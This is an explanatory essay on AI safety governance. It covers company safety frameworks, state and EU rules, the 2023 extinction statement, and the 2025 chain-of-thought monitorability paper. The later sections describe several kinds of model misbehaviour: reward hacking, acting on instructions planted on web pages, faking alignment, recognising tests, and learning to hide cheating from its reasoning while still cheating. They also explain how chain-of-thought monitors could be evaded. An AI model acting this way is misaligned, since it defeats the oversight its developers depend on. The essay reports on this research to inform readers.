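| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework | 17 May 2024 | Version 3.1, from April 2026 |
| Seoul commitments | 21 May 2024 | Still voluntary |
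| EU Code of Practice | 10 July 2025 | Voluntary way to comply with a binding law |
| California's SB 53 | Signed September 2025 | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Signed December 2025 | Takes effect in January 2027 |

Anthropic built its policy on if-then rules. If a model passed a capability threshold, such as being able to help make biological weapons, the company had to introduce stricter safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described this as a promise not to train or deploy a potentially catastrophic model without measures that kept the risk acceptable. In October 2024 Anthropic admitted that it had finished one round of tests three days late and had run some of them without basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. But Anthropic (2026) credits the rules with pushing it to develop better filters for dangerous chemical and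 biological content, which it put into use in May 2025.

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped the unconditional promise. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates the company's own plans, which don't depend on what rivals do, from more demanding recommendations for the whole industry, which it "cannot commit to following" alone. Anthropic argues that if one careful developer paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace. It also made some commitments that apply only when it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. In the earlier two-developer example, this means Anthropic will keep the more burdensome practice only if p is high.

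In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, GovAI, a research organisation where two of the 2023 authors worked, judged that being honest about constraints is better than keeping commitments a company won't follow in practice. It also worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies. Both points seem right. The old promise would have been most valuable when it became hard to keep, and Anthropic withdrew it before then.

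Zinner (2026) reported in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that within nine months, in a stock-market filing on 10 November, Anthropic stated that it had met the policy's major threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up AI research. The company based this on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. One way to meet the threshold is for progress to run at twice its normal rate, with automation plausibly responsible for much of the increase. If a normal year multiplies effective computing power by 9, a year at the doubled rate multiplies it by 9 × 9 = 81.

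METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) had already agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but considered it plausible that the models had crossed the threshold. According to Zinner, METR calculated from Anthropic's private figures that progress was 1.97 times as fast as normal, just short of the required 2.

The measures Anthropic had planned for this threshold include security research, detailed records of its AI development and more thorough alignment tests, but not a halt to releases. On 30 November, however, the company announced that it had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). The pause was more cautious than the company's weakened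 policy required, but the company could end it whenever it chose.

OpenAI loosened its policy earlier. AGORA's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)* summarises the December 2023 version as limiting development and deployment according to a model's level of risk. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had previously ruled out releasing any model above "medium" risk, but under the April 2025 version would consider releasing a "high risk" model if it had taken appropriate steps to reduce the danger. That change may be smaller than it sounds, because the 2023 version rated models after taking their safeguards into account. Two other changes were more serious. OpenAI moved manipulation out of the framework and into its terms of service. It also made its caution depend on what competitors do, as Anthropic's rewrite did, because it would now consider releasing even a "critical risk" model if a rival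 had already released a similar one.

By contrast, Google DeepMind's latest revision of its framework raised the security standard for models that people could misuse, adding protection against insiders, according to the newsletter analysis *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. The analysis criticised the framework for still relying on the company's own judgment, with little accountability to outsiders.

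### What governments adopted

At the Seoul summit, companies promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and to define the point at which a model's risks would become intolerable. This was close to a promise to write a frontier safety policy. METR counted twelve published policies in 2025. At least sixteen companies had signed, so several apparently missed the deadline.

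The newest voluntary agreement would increase outside checking of AI developers. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of six companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, signed an accord under which developers of frontier models should have an independent external auditor and a board committee that oversees safety. Trump called the accord morally binding, but Mascellino (2026) notes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that it creates no regulatory requirements.

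The EU's Code of Practice has more force because the duties behind it come from the EU's AI Act. Companies may choose whether to sign the code, and Meta declined in 2025, but those duties apply to non-signatories as well. For the most capable models, the code calls for a written safety framework, tests before release and, in many cases, independent outside evaluation. The European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models since August 2026.

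California's law requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and report serious incidents to the state. It defines catastrophe more broadly than the 2023 paper, starting at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars of damage. New York's law imposes similar duties, and Illinois has also passed a frontier safety law. The sponsors of all three laws still thought the situation was urgent in September 2026. In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*, Bores, Gounardes and colleagues (2026) warned that AI was likely to advance faster than governments could act, and asked developers to agree on a way to pace it themselves.

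These laws have already affected what companies write down. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published the *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document explaining how its practices fit the California law and the EU code. It has risk tiers for cyber-offence, weapons, loss of control and harmful manipulation, the same four risks that the EU code singles out. OpenAI had removed the manipulation category from its own policy a year earlier, and regulation brought it back.

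One weakness of the California law is that a developer can rewrite the framework it must follow, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons. The law doesn't set a test that a model has to pass. Shevlane and colleagues had wanted regulators to make clear that models posing extreme risks should not be deployed, and to require external audits. In November 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) was still proposing testing and auditing as principles for future legislation.

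### Why passing the tests doesn't show that a model is safe

A test can show that a model has a dangerous capability, but a failure to find one may only mean that the testers didn't look in the right way. Alignment tests can also miss rare behaviour. Suppose, for illustration, that a model does something harmful in one conversation out of 10,000. The chance that it does nothing harmful in 1,000 independent test conversations is 0.9999^1000, or about 90%. In a million conversations with the public, it would do something harmful in about 100. This calculation also assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as in use, which a model with good situational awareness might not do.

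Shevlane and colleagues acknowledged that evaluation, though "necessary", was "not sufficient". They noted that GPT-3 had existed for many months before researchers discovered that prompting it to reason step by step greatly improved its results. They also warned that a model could deliberately behave well during a test, and that developers might train models to pass the tests without making them safer, much as Volkswagen designed cars to pass emissions tests. They thought developers could still trust good results too much and release risky models.

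Three years of practice have supported these worries and added another, that test results can be inconclusive. By February 2026 Anthropic's models were passing most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that it was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to settle the matter, but the results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models had come out by the time such studies finished. The company had hoped that clear test results would persuade governments and rivals to act, and it found that uncertain ones made a weak case. Anthropic's *Risk Report*, published in August 2026, lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

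Testing is still useful despite this objection. The Astra results gave OpenAI a reason to slow down, and without tests it might have learned of the model's abilities from an attack. The objection applies mainly to policies that treat a clean result as permission to go ahead.

### How far the paper was responsible

The paper's requests to frontier developers were partly specific. Shevlane and colleagues asked them to pay for research on evaluations, give outsiders access to models, educate policymakers, and write internal policies for running tests, reporting the results and responding to them. An outsider can check whether a company has such a policy. But the paper set no deadline and didn't specify which results should stop a release, so even a weak policy would meet the request.

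The paper called for company policies and mandatory audits. Anthropic published such a policy within four months, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind had done so by the paper's first anniversary. The call for audits has had much less success, especially in the United States.

This work was already largely under way. ARC Evals had tested GPT-4 and Claude before the paper appeared, and Shevlane and colleagues described those tests. METR was developing the idea of a safety policy in the same year. Anthropic claims that its own example encouraged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to follow. It has an interest in saying so, but the order of publication is consistent with its claim.

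Several of the paper's authors also took part in later AI safety work. Allan Dafoe, its last author, was one of three people who announced Google DeepMind's framework in 2024. Bengio and Markus Anderljung, another author, helped lead the drafting of the EU code, and Leung became chief technology officer of the British AI safety institute. They may have brought the paper's ideas to these roles, or got the roles because they already held such ideas.

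The developers that adopted safety policies don't cite the paper prominently. Anthropic's 2026 account of how these policies spread doesn't mention it, and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) credits only "the broader conversation" about such frameworks. The paper most likely had its greatest effect inside Google DeepMind, where ten of its authors worked and which published its own policy almost a year later. Only interviews or internal documents could confirm this.

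## The 2023 statement on extinction risk

On 30 May 2023, six days after Shevlane and colleagues published their paper on testing, the Center for AI Safety released a 22-word statement. Its signatories declared that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside ...".

### A sentence that rivals could sign

David Krueger, a machine-learning professor at the University of Montreal, later told a Canadian parliamentary committee that he had initiated the statement. He said that extinction had been taboo for most of his career, and that researchers feared raising it would hurt their careers. In *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023), Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, described the statement as a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had expressed their worries only in private.

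Hendrycks told Roose that the organisers kept the statement short to unite experts who disagreed about which risks mattered most and what to do about them. He said a list of 30 possible interventions would have diluted the message. The organisers first showed the statement to a few prominent people, including Geoffrey Hinton, who had left Google that month to speak more freely. It then reached the big developers, where some employees signed it.

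More than 350 people had signed by the day of publication. The organisers verified them by email or personal contact, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). Others could apply to sign only if they were AI scientists or "notable figures". TheWrap's *AI Leaders Warn* gives this as the reason the musician Grimes is on the same list as staff from OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

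The Center for AI Safety lists Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic among the signatories, along with Yoshua Bengio, two senior Microsoft executives, several professors at Chinese institutions and Ted Lieu, a member of the US Congress. Meta's leaders had not signed, and CIO Dive found no signatories from Amazon or Hugging Face.

The statement doesn't give a probability, so someone who puts the risk of extinction at 1% and someone who puts it at 50% can both honestly sign it, and neither has to change anything at work. Altman had already warned a Senate subcommittee that the technology could "go quite wrong", so he risked little by signing and revealed little about his views. A signature probably meant more from an employee who had never spoken publicly about the risk.

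### Two statements that made demands

Signatories of the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* letter, published two months earlier, included Bengio, Stuart Russell, Elon Musk and Emad Mostaque, who ran the image-generation company Stability AI. The Decoder also noted three DeepMind researchers among them. But Roose reported that few people at the leading developers signed, and none of those companies paused.

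In October 2025 the institute made a stronger demand, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI vastly more capable than humans, until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers can build it safely and "strong public buy-in". Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) lists the Duke and Duchess of Sussex and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, among the signatories. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* also lists five Nobel laureates. Stephen's Lighthouse's *Open letter demands halt to superintelligence development* reports that leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI and Meta did not sign, though Leo Gao, an OpenAI employee, did.

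| Statement | Request | Signatures | Leaders of frontier developers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Stop training the most powerful systems for at least six months | Over 50,000 within two months | None from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic or Meta | No pause |
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | Make the risk a global priority | Over 350 on the first day | Heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic | Too vague to check |
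| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | Ban development until two conditions hold | 134,015 on the Future of Life Institute's list in mid-2026 | None from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI or Meta | No ban |

The signature counts aren't comparable, because the Center for AI Safety restricted who could sign. The column on developers' leaders is more informative. It shows that the heads of three competing companies signed the text that required nothing of them, but did not sign the two that would have stopped their main work.

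Altman supported some restrictions on AI development. In the week before the extinction statement, he and two colleagues proposed an international agency for AI safety, modelled on the one that oversees nuclear energy. He also supported government licences for the makers of the most advanced models. These proposals would have placed burdens on OpenAI, but they would also have applied to its rivals and let OpenAI's work continue in the meantime.

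Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (September 2026) reported that Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed banning superintelligence and was organising a briefing for senators on AI's dangers.

### Why experts signed the pause letter

The best evidence of what such signatures mean comes from *Why They're Worried* (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023), a study written for a course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Struckman and Kupiec emailed the first hundred signatories of the pause letter whose addresses were public and nearly every early signatory connected with MIT. They sent 143 emails, received 37 contributions, and spoke to 21 of the signatories.

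Some had signed a text they largely rejected. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line". Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University thought both the request and the reasons for it were wrong, but expected the famous names to give the letter "a potential for public impact". One anonymous signatory hadn't read the whole letter.

Benjamin Kuipers of the University of Michigan thought a pause was unlikely, partly because companies didn't trust one another to stop. In the earlier two-developer example, this distrust corresponds to a low value of p, which signatures from outsiders would do little to raise. Peter Reiner, a neuroethicist, was more hopeful and believed that companies had slowed down, but admitted that this was impossible to know.

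The signatories' worries included disinformation, fraud, unemployment and people's emotional attachment to chatbots. James Koppel, a programming researcher, worried most about extinction and argued that nobody should develop an AI with even a 1% chance of wiping out humanity.

Struckman and Kupiec acknowledge a very small sample and "unabashed sampling bias". People who answer such an email may have more to say, and perhaps more reservations to explain, than those who ignore it. The participants also approved how the study represented them. The study is still good evidence that people can sign despite strong disagreement, since a few cases are enough to show that, but it is much weaker evidence of how many of the letter's 50,000 signatories felt the same way.

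The results may not carry over to the extinction statement, because a person who signs a single sentence has less to disagree with. One interviewee, Andrew Barto, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, signed both texts. In his interview, he worried about systems that pursue a badly specified objective, but also about propaganda and careless engineering. He said a civil engineer with a new kind of bridge wouldn't just build one and let the public try it.

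### What governments did before and after

*AISN #28* (2023), the Center for AI Safety's review of its year, claimed that the statement had "significantly affected the thinking of top leaders in the US and UK". As evidence, it cited a reply from then British prime minister Rishi Sunak, an answer from the White House press secretary, and a speech in which the president of the European Commission quoted the statement in full.

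The UK government announced funding for a Foundation Model Taskforce before the statement came out, in *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce* (24 April 2023). Ministers had first mentioned the taskforce in March. They promised safe and reliable AI, but justified the spending mainly by economic growth, better public services and national control of the technology.

On 24 May, six days before the statement came out, Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, three of its main signatories. According to the UK government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), they discussed risks ranging from disinformation to "existential threats". After the statement came out, Sunak told broadcasters that the government was "looking very carefully at this", and STV News' *Sunak 'looking very carefully' at risk of extinction posed by AI* quotes him pointing to the meeting as part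 of his response.

On 7 June the UK government announced that it would host a global summit on AI safety. Sunak was still cautious about saying that AI could cause extinction. When asked at London Tech Week whether he believed in an existential risk, he talked first about jobs and misuse and then described what other people were saying, according to The Independent's *Sunak steps up call for UK to lead on AI regulation*.

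On 26 October, Sunak (2023) quoted the whole sentence in *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, the clearest sign of its influence. He argued that leaders have a responsibility to act when so many of the biggest developers warn of such risks. That argument depends on who had signed, and the pause letter couldn't have supported it nearly as well. Sunak then announced the world's first AI safety institute, but he also called the loss of control over AI an unlikely risk that nobody needed to lose sleep over, and he declined to "rush to regulate".

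The summit took place at Bletchley Park the following week. Quartz's *Sunak says agreements at UK summit tip the balance* reports that 28 nations, including the United States and China, agreed to work towards shared responsibility for AI risks. Bengio agreed to chair a report on the state of the science.

Between April and October, the British government's case for spending on AI moved from growth towards safety. The statement probably helped, since Sunak used it to justify the change, but other events may have contributed too. GPT-4, the pause letter and Hinton's resignation all came within about three months of it. Some signatories could also persuade ministers more directly. Hassabis advised the government on AI, and the Center for AI Safety was one of the taskforce's main technical advisers for the scientific part of the summit.

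The American evidence is weaker. Altman and Amodei had met President Biden and Vice President Harris earlier in May, and Altman had asked senators for regulation. When a reporter raised the statement, the press secretary gave a generic reply that the country must first mitigate AI's risks to seize its opportunities. Biden signed an executive order on safe AI on 30 October (The Republic of Agora, 2024). The order required developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government, but it didn't cite the statement. President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

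In September 2023, the European Commission's president went further than the White House by quoting the sentence, but the Commission had proposed the EU's AI Act more than two years earlier.

### The objection that extinction distracts from present harms

Many critics thought the statement drew attention to the wrong problem. A June 2023 editorial in *Nature* was titled "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar* (Price, 2024) quotes the journal's editors as comparing the warnings to "a magician's sleight of hand" that hides the real issues, and as adding that such talk suits technology companies. On this view, extinction is speculation, and the time ministers spend on it is taken from harms that are already hurting people, such as biased decisions, disinformation and fake pornography.

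A House of Lords committee agreed that fears for human existence were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers, though it didn't rule out catastrophe. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports the committee's view and adds that the priority given to extinction reflects the fears of wealthy countries, while people in poorer ones already live with AI-driven disinformation.

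Price, a philosopher at Cambridge, replies that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before people should take it seriously. Commercial aviation has roughly 100,000 flights a day, and Price assumes three serious accidents a year, or about one for every ten million flights. Price treats this rate as a very rough upper limit on the risk people should accept from a technology that could end the species. Price also sees no reason why governments can't deal with both kinds of harm.

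This is a good reply to anyone who thinks extinction is too unlikely to discuss, but it doesn't settle whether discussing extinction takes attention away from other harms, which is a question of fact. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk (2025)* breaks the claim that it does into two steps. Talk of extinction would have to cause something, such as extra hype and investment, and that would have to draw attention away from present harms. Both steps are doubtful. ChatGPT could explain both the investment and the talk of extinction. The paper accepts that executives who resist regulation and promote self-regulation could be a distraction.

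Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested how such narratives affect the public. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 participants: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. They assigned some participants to read five headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity. Other groups read about AI's present harms or its benefits, and a control group saw no headlines. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in tone wouldn't affect the results.

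Participants then rated various outcomes. If the objection is right, people who have just read about extinction should rate present harms as less serious. The table shows how much the extinction headlines changed those ratings.

| Rating of present harms | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether AI can cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 | | +0.12 |
| How likely they are (1 to 10) | | +0.36 | +0.07 |
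| How great their impact would be (1 to 10) | | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Hoes and Gilardi preregistered 69 hypotheses. Even if none of the effects were real, 69 tests at the usual 5% level would produce about 3.5 significant results by chance, so they also adjusted their results for the number of tests. After adjustment, only the +0.18 in Study 1 is clearly significant, and it is the opposite of what the objection predicts. The extinction headlines did raise belief that AI could cause a catastrophe, by 0.28 points out of 5 in Study 1 and 0.25 in Study 3. Participants in every group of Study 3 still considered present harms more likely than existential ones.

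The −0.42 in Study 2 is the one result that favours the critics. Its adjusted p-value of 0.051 is just above the usual cut-off of 0.05, but that does not show that there was no effect. The larger Study 3 did not reproduce the result, however. Calculated from the published figures, Study 3's margin of error is about 0.3 points either way, so its result is hard to reconcile with a fall of more than about 0.2 points on the ten-point scale. The results may differ because Study 2's participants were British, or because each of them rated only one present harm instead of several.

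The experiments are good evidence that a few headlines don't make ordinary people stop caring about present harms, but much weaker evidence about how legislators and funders respond. Committees have a fixed number of hearings and foundations have a fixed budget, so they may have to choose between concerns that a person can hold at once. Participants also saw the headlines once and answered immediately, while a minister may hear the same warning from advisers for months. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models (2026)* likewise treats the results as evidence against distraction in individuals, but not as an answer about funding, expertise or the attention of regulators.

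A proper test would compare hearings, grants and regulators' staff time before and after May 2023. The British evidence is only suggestive. Sunak quoted the statement in the same speech in which he declined to rush into regulation, which seems to fit the critics' fears. But his government had set out its light approach to regulation in a white paper in March, before the statement, and he asked the new institute to study bias and disinformation as well as extreme risks.

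### How much the statement changed

The statement didn't ask for a specific action, so it can't be judged by whether that action followed. The British institute and summit are the best candidates for results of the statement. The institute's funding and the talks with developers were already under way, but the statement may well have affected how the government presented them and how ambitious it was. The statement was cited more prominently than most documents of its kind, with a prime minister and the president of the European Commission both repeating it word for word.

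The Center for AI Safety also claimed that the statement had made extinction an acceptable subject of public debate. That fits the aim in the statement's preamble, and the signatures of three company heads must have made the subject harder to dismiss as a fringe concern. On policy, however, Krueger told the Canadian committee that the world was still not taking the steps needed to reduce the risk.

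## The 2025 paper on monitoring chains of thought

On 15 July 2025, 41 researchers published *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a short position paper. Many AI models now work through a problem in writing before they answer, and people can read what they write. Korbak and colleagues argue that this gives developers an unusual opportunity to catch a model that is about to misbehave, but that ordinary changes in how companies build models could take that opportunity away. They asked frontier developers to measure how well the written reasoning reveals misbehaviour, publish the results, and consider them when deciding how to train and release models.

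### How the monitoring works

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. By 2022, researchers had found that models solve harder problems when asked to reason step by step first. They call the resulting text a chain of thought. Developers later trained models to write long chains of thought without being asked. OpenAI released a preview of the first of these reasoning models, o1, in September 2024, according to *Researchers from top AI labs including Google, OpenAI, and Anthropic warn* (Nolan, 2025).

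Developers typically train a reasoning model by giving it problems and rewarding correct answers, regardless of the reasoning that led to them. They also train the model's answers to look helpful and harmless, so an answer will rarely admit to bad intentions. The reasoning is under less pressure to look good and may therefore reveal intentions that the answer leaves out.

A chain-of-thought monitor is an automated system, often a second language model, that reads a model's reasoning and other relevant information and flags anything suspicious. The developer can then block the model's response, replace it with a safer one or examine it more closely. For example, someone who saw only the finished code might not notice that a programming agent had written it just to pass the tests. But when models have cheated this way, their reasoning has often included explicit phrases like "Let's hack". Korbak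 and colleagues also quote the reasoning of a model tricked by instructions planted on a web page: "I'm transferring money because the website instructed me to".

Monitoring can be useful even if most of the alarms are false. Suppose an agent takes a million actions, 100 of them harmful, and the monitor flags 90% of the harmful actions and 5% of the rest. It flags 90 harmful actions and about 50,000 harmless ones, so fewer than one alarm in 500 is real. A company wouldn't want its staff to investigate every alarm, but it could make the agent retry each flagged step, which would add only about 5% to the number of steps. Korbak and colleagues make this point without numbers. They also warn that most of the risk may come from a hacker or a misaligned model trying to evade the monitor, which ordinary accuracy figures don't measure.

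Researchers also read chains of thought to check their tests. The reasoning may show that a model memorised the answer during training, failed because of a bug in the test software, or recognised that it was being tested. In some experiments, models that only pretended to share their developers' goals revealed this in their reasoning before doing anything wrong.

### The authors and their aims

The two lead authors were Tomek Korbak, who worked at the UK AI Security Institute, and Mikita Balesni, who worked at Apollo Research, a non-profit that tests models for deception. The three senior authors came from competing developers: Bowen Baker from OpenAI, Rohin Shah from Google DeepMind and Vlad Mikulik from Anthropic. Having lead authors from outside these companies probably helped.

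Google DeepMind employed 11 of the authors, OpenAI and the British institute six each, Anthropic five and Meta one. The other 12 came from non-profits, universities and other companies, including Amazon. Several had worked on earlier statements. Yoshua Bengio and Allan Dafoe co-wrote the 2023 paper on testing, and Dan Hendrycks directs the organisation that published the extinction statement. Some also had power over their employers' decisions. Shane Legg co-founded DeepMind, Jakub Pachocki was OpenAI's chief scientist, and Mark Chen was its chief research officer.

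The four endorsers were Geoffrey Hinton, Ilya Sutskever of Safe Superintelligence, John Schulman of Thinking Machines and Samuel Bowman of Anthropic. Schulman had co-written *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* nine years earlier.

Little is public about how the paper was drafted. Korbak, who had moved to OpenAI by November 2025, gave the fullest account at the end of a talk, *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety* (Korbak, 2025). He said that he and Balesni wrote the paper and that Baker, Mikulik and Shah advised them. The roles of the other 36 authors are unclear. The paper lists them alphabetically between the first and senior authors, as does the British institute's page for the paper, so the order doesn't show who did what. Neither the paper nor the talk explains how the organisers chose these people or which sentences they changed to get everyone to agree.

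A discussion on the forum LessWrong, where four of the authors had posted the paper, shows that the authors did not fully agree. A reader, Brendan Long, quoted a sentence about why people should be wary of the step-by-step reasoning of older models. Shah thought he somewhat disagreed with the sentence and asked where it came from, because he could not find it in the paper. After another reader pointed out that it was in the first paragraph of the first section, Shah endorsed the argument behind it but wished the wording were slightly different. He added that the authors would surely disagree about some of the exact claims at that level of detail.

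Daniel Kokotajlo, another author, noted in the same discussion that nobody from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute was on the list. The institute is one of the oldest organisations working on the dangers of superintelligence, and one of the most pessimistic. Kokotajlo believed that the organisers had not invited it. He did not say why, and he was still very happy with the paper.

The authors said they spoke for themselves, which is slightly at odds with how their employers treated the paper. The British institute lists it as its own research, Apollo Research includes it among its science papers, and the data company Scale AI has a page for it. But listing a paper does not commit an organisation to following its advice.

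In an interview with TechCrunch, Baker called the paper "a mechanism to get more research and attention on this topic" before the opportunity disappeared, as quoted by Al-Sibai in *Top AI Researchers Concerned They're Losing the Ability to Understand*. In their announcement, Korbak and colleagues presented monitoring as a medium-term measure that might not work on a superintelligent system, even one that still reasoned in English. They hoped that a longer period of readable reasoning would let researchers study capable models and practise other safety techniques while doing so was easier.

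The paper does give a warning, but it is mostly about an advantage that developers already had and could keep, the ability to monitor chains of thought. Journalists made it sound more alarming. Nolan's headline was about researchers losing the ability to understand advanced models, and Al-Sibai wrote that researchers were admitting they didn't feel entirely in control. Al-Sibai also counted Elon Musk's company xAI among the participants because Hendrycks advised it, although Hendrycks gave the Center for AI Safety as his affiliation.

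### Why a model has to write things down

The central argument depends on the transformer, the design behind nearly all leading language models. A transformer processes text through a stack of layers. Each layer can use results from the layers below it, for the current token and earlier ones, but not from the layers above it. At the top of the stack, the model picks the next token and adds it to the text, then starts again at the bottom with the new token as part of its input. The written token is the only way for a result from a high layer to get back to a low one.

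This limits how many steps the model can do in a row without writing. Suppose a model has 100 layers and each layer does one step of a calculation. However long the prompt is, no chain of steps can be longer than 100 unless it passes through a token the model has written. If the model writes 1,000 tokens, the longest possible chain is about 1,000 × 100 = 100,000 steps, and it has to pass through the text repeatedly.

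Some tasks need a long chain of thought. One example is squaring a 20-digit number, keeping the middle 20 digits, and repeating this 500 times. Each round depends on the one before, so the model can't easily do the rounds in parallel and has to write down the intermediate results, as a person would on paper. Korbak and colleagues cite Li and colleagues (2024), who showed theoretically that a transformer with a chain of thought can solve problems that it couldn't solve without one.

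So far, the argument shows only that some of the information a model uses on a hard task must be in the text. People might still be unable to understand it, since a model could in principle use ordinary words as a private code. Korbak and colleagues think this is unlikely by default, because models learn from huge amounts of human writing and tend to use words as people do. They say transformers have an "externalized reasoning property", meaning that on hard enough tasks a transformer must use its chain of thought as working memory, and that people can normally understand what it writes there. The first claim follows from the transformer's design, but the second is an observation about current models and could stop being true.

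To argue that this property helps with safety, Korbak and colleagues also have to assume that the worst things a model could do are hard. Breaking into a well-defended network or escaping from a developer's computers unnoticed takes planning, which requires working memory. They think this assumption holds for many of the most severe risks but call it an open question. Their doubt is reasonable, because an agent with access to a company's only backup could delete it with a single command, and companies are giving agents more access of this kind.

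Korbak and colleagues therefore separate two reasons why a model might reveal its plans. The first is necessity: the model can't do the task without writing, just as most people need paper to multiply two ten-digit numbers. The second is propensity, a habit of writing things down even when it doesn't need to, like a person adding 2 and 3 aloud. Monitoring that depends on propensity can still catch misbehaviour, but a model could lose the habit or learn to suppress it, so finding nothing is weak evidence that the model is safe.

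Nobody knew how much of the success of monitoring up to 2025 came from models needing to write out their reasoning and how much came from habit. Models that wrote "Let's hack" may not have needed to write it. Korbak (2025) mentions some evidence that the habit is hard to break, since models often cannot keep a piece of information out of their reasoning even when instructed to.

### Four ways to lose it

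Korbak and colleagues describe four developments that could make chains of thought less useful for monitoring, even if no developer wants to hide a model's reasoning.

The simplest way chains of thought could become unreadable is through more training of the usual kind. If a developer rewards only correct answers, nothing rewards readable English in the reasoning before them. Earlier experiments had found that language models trained like this can drift away from normal language. Ryan Greenblatt, a co-author, gave an example on LessWrong from an OpenAI model, whose notes on a programming task were fragments such as "But C++ uses wide string. But test? Let's inspect test." A programmer could still follow most of it. By November 2025, according to Korbak, models were already using some words in peculiar ways, though it was unclear how much this hampered monitoring.

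Developers can also damage the chain of thought by training it directly. They might reward reasoning that is shorter, follows a certain style or contains nothing offensive. The most tempting version is to penalise a model whenever its reasoning mentions cheating. Kokotajlo expected companies to notice that this lowers the rate of bad behaviour and to come under commercial pressure to do it. However, a model can earn the same reward by cheating without mentioning it. Baker and colleagues at OpenAI had reported this danger in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* in March 2025, four months before the joint paper.

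A developer can affect the reasoning without training it directly. The same network produces the reasoning and the answer, so training the answers to look good may change the reasoning too. If the people who rate answers can see the reasoning, it may influence their ratings. A developer might also use a monitor to find tasks on which a model cheats, repair those tasks and train again. Over many rounds, this could favour models whose cheating the monitor doesn't detect.

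The last threat is a new model design. Researchers had already built experimental models that pass long lists of numbers, instead of written tokens, from one step to the next. Such a model could work through a long chain of steps without writing anything, so the argument from necessity would no longer apply. Korbak called this probably the most worrying of the four threats. *On keeping chains of thought monitorable*, a post about a later policy paper, agrees, because researchers still find it very hard to interpret a model's internal numbers.

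### Whether the text reflects the real reasoning

The obvious technical objection is that a model's written reasoning may have little to do with how it reaches its answer. Turpin and colleagues found good evidence for this in 2023. They gave models example questions in which the correct answer was always option A. The models then leaned towards A on new questions, but justified their choices in writing without mentioning the pattern. Two of the researchers, Julian Michael and Ethan Perez, later co-wrote the monitorability paper, and a third, Bowman, endorsed it, so they evidently didn't think their result made monitoring useless.

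Long objected on LessWrong that training rewards reasoning for leading to a good answer, while almost nothing rewards it for accurately describing what the model is doing. Shah replied that almost nothing rewards good grammar in the reasoning either, yet models often write grammatically. Greenblatt, his co-author, doubted that OpenAI's and DeepSeek's models do. Shah accepted that pressure to keep reasoning short could ruin the grammar. But he thought that even one reasoning model with good grammar would show that people can't predict what a chain of thought will be like just from what the developer rewards.

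Long then gave a better argument. If training shaped the reasoning only to reach correct answers, users shouldn't be able to change its style or spoil its conclusions just by asking. Yet they could get Gemini to reason in emoji and Claude to reason its way to a wrong answer. This suggests that the training that makes answers agreeable affects the reasoning as well. Long also described new research in which a model learned to stop mentioning cheating in its answers, then stopped mentioning it in its chain of thought too, but kept cheating.

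Rauno Arike, another reader, thought the first part of this had a simpler explanation. Developers usually train a model to follow instructions before they train it to reason, and the model retains some of the earlier training. Arike told two DeepSeek models to write the word "think" 20 times in their reasoning and then stop. The ordinary model had no difficulty, but the reasoning model was likely to go on thinking for more than a minute. Training in reasoning had therefore made its chain of thought different from its normal output, at least in that case.

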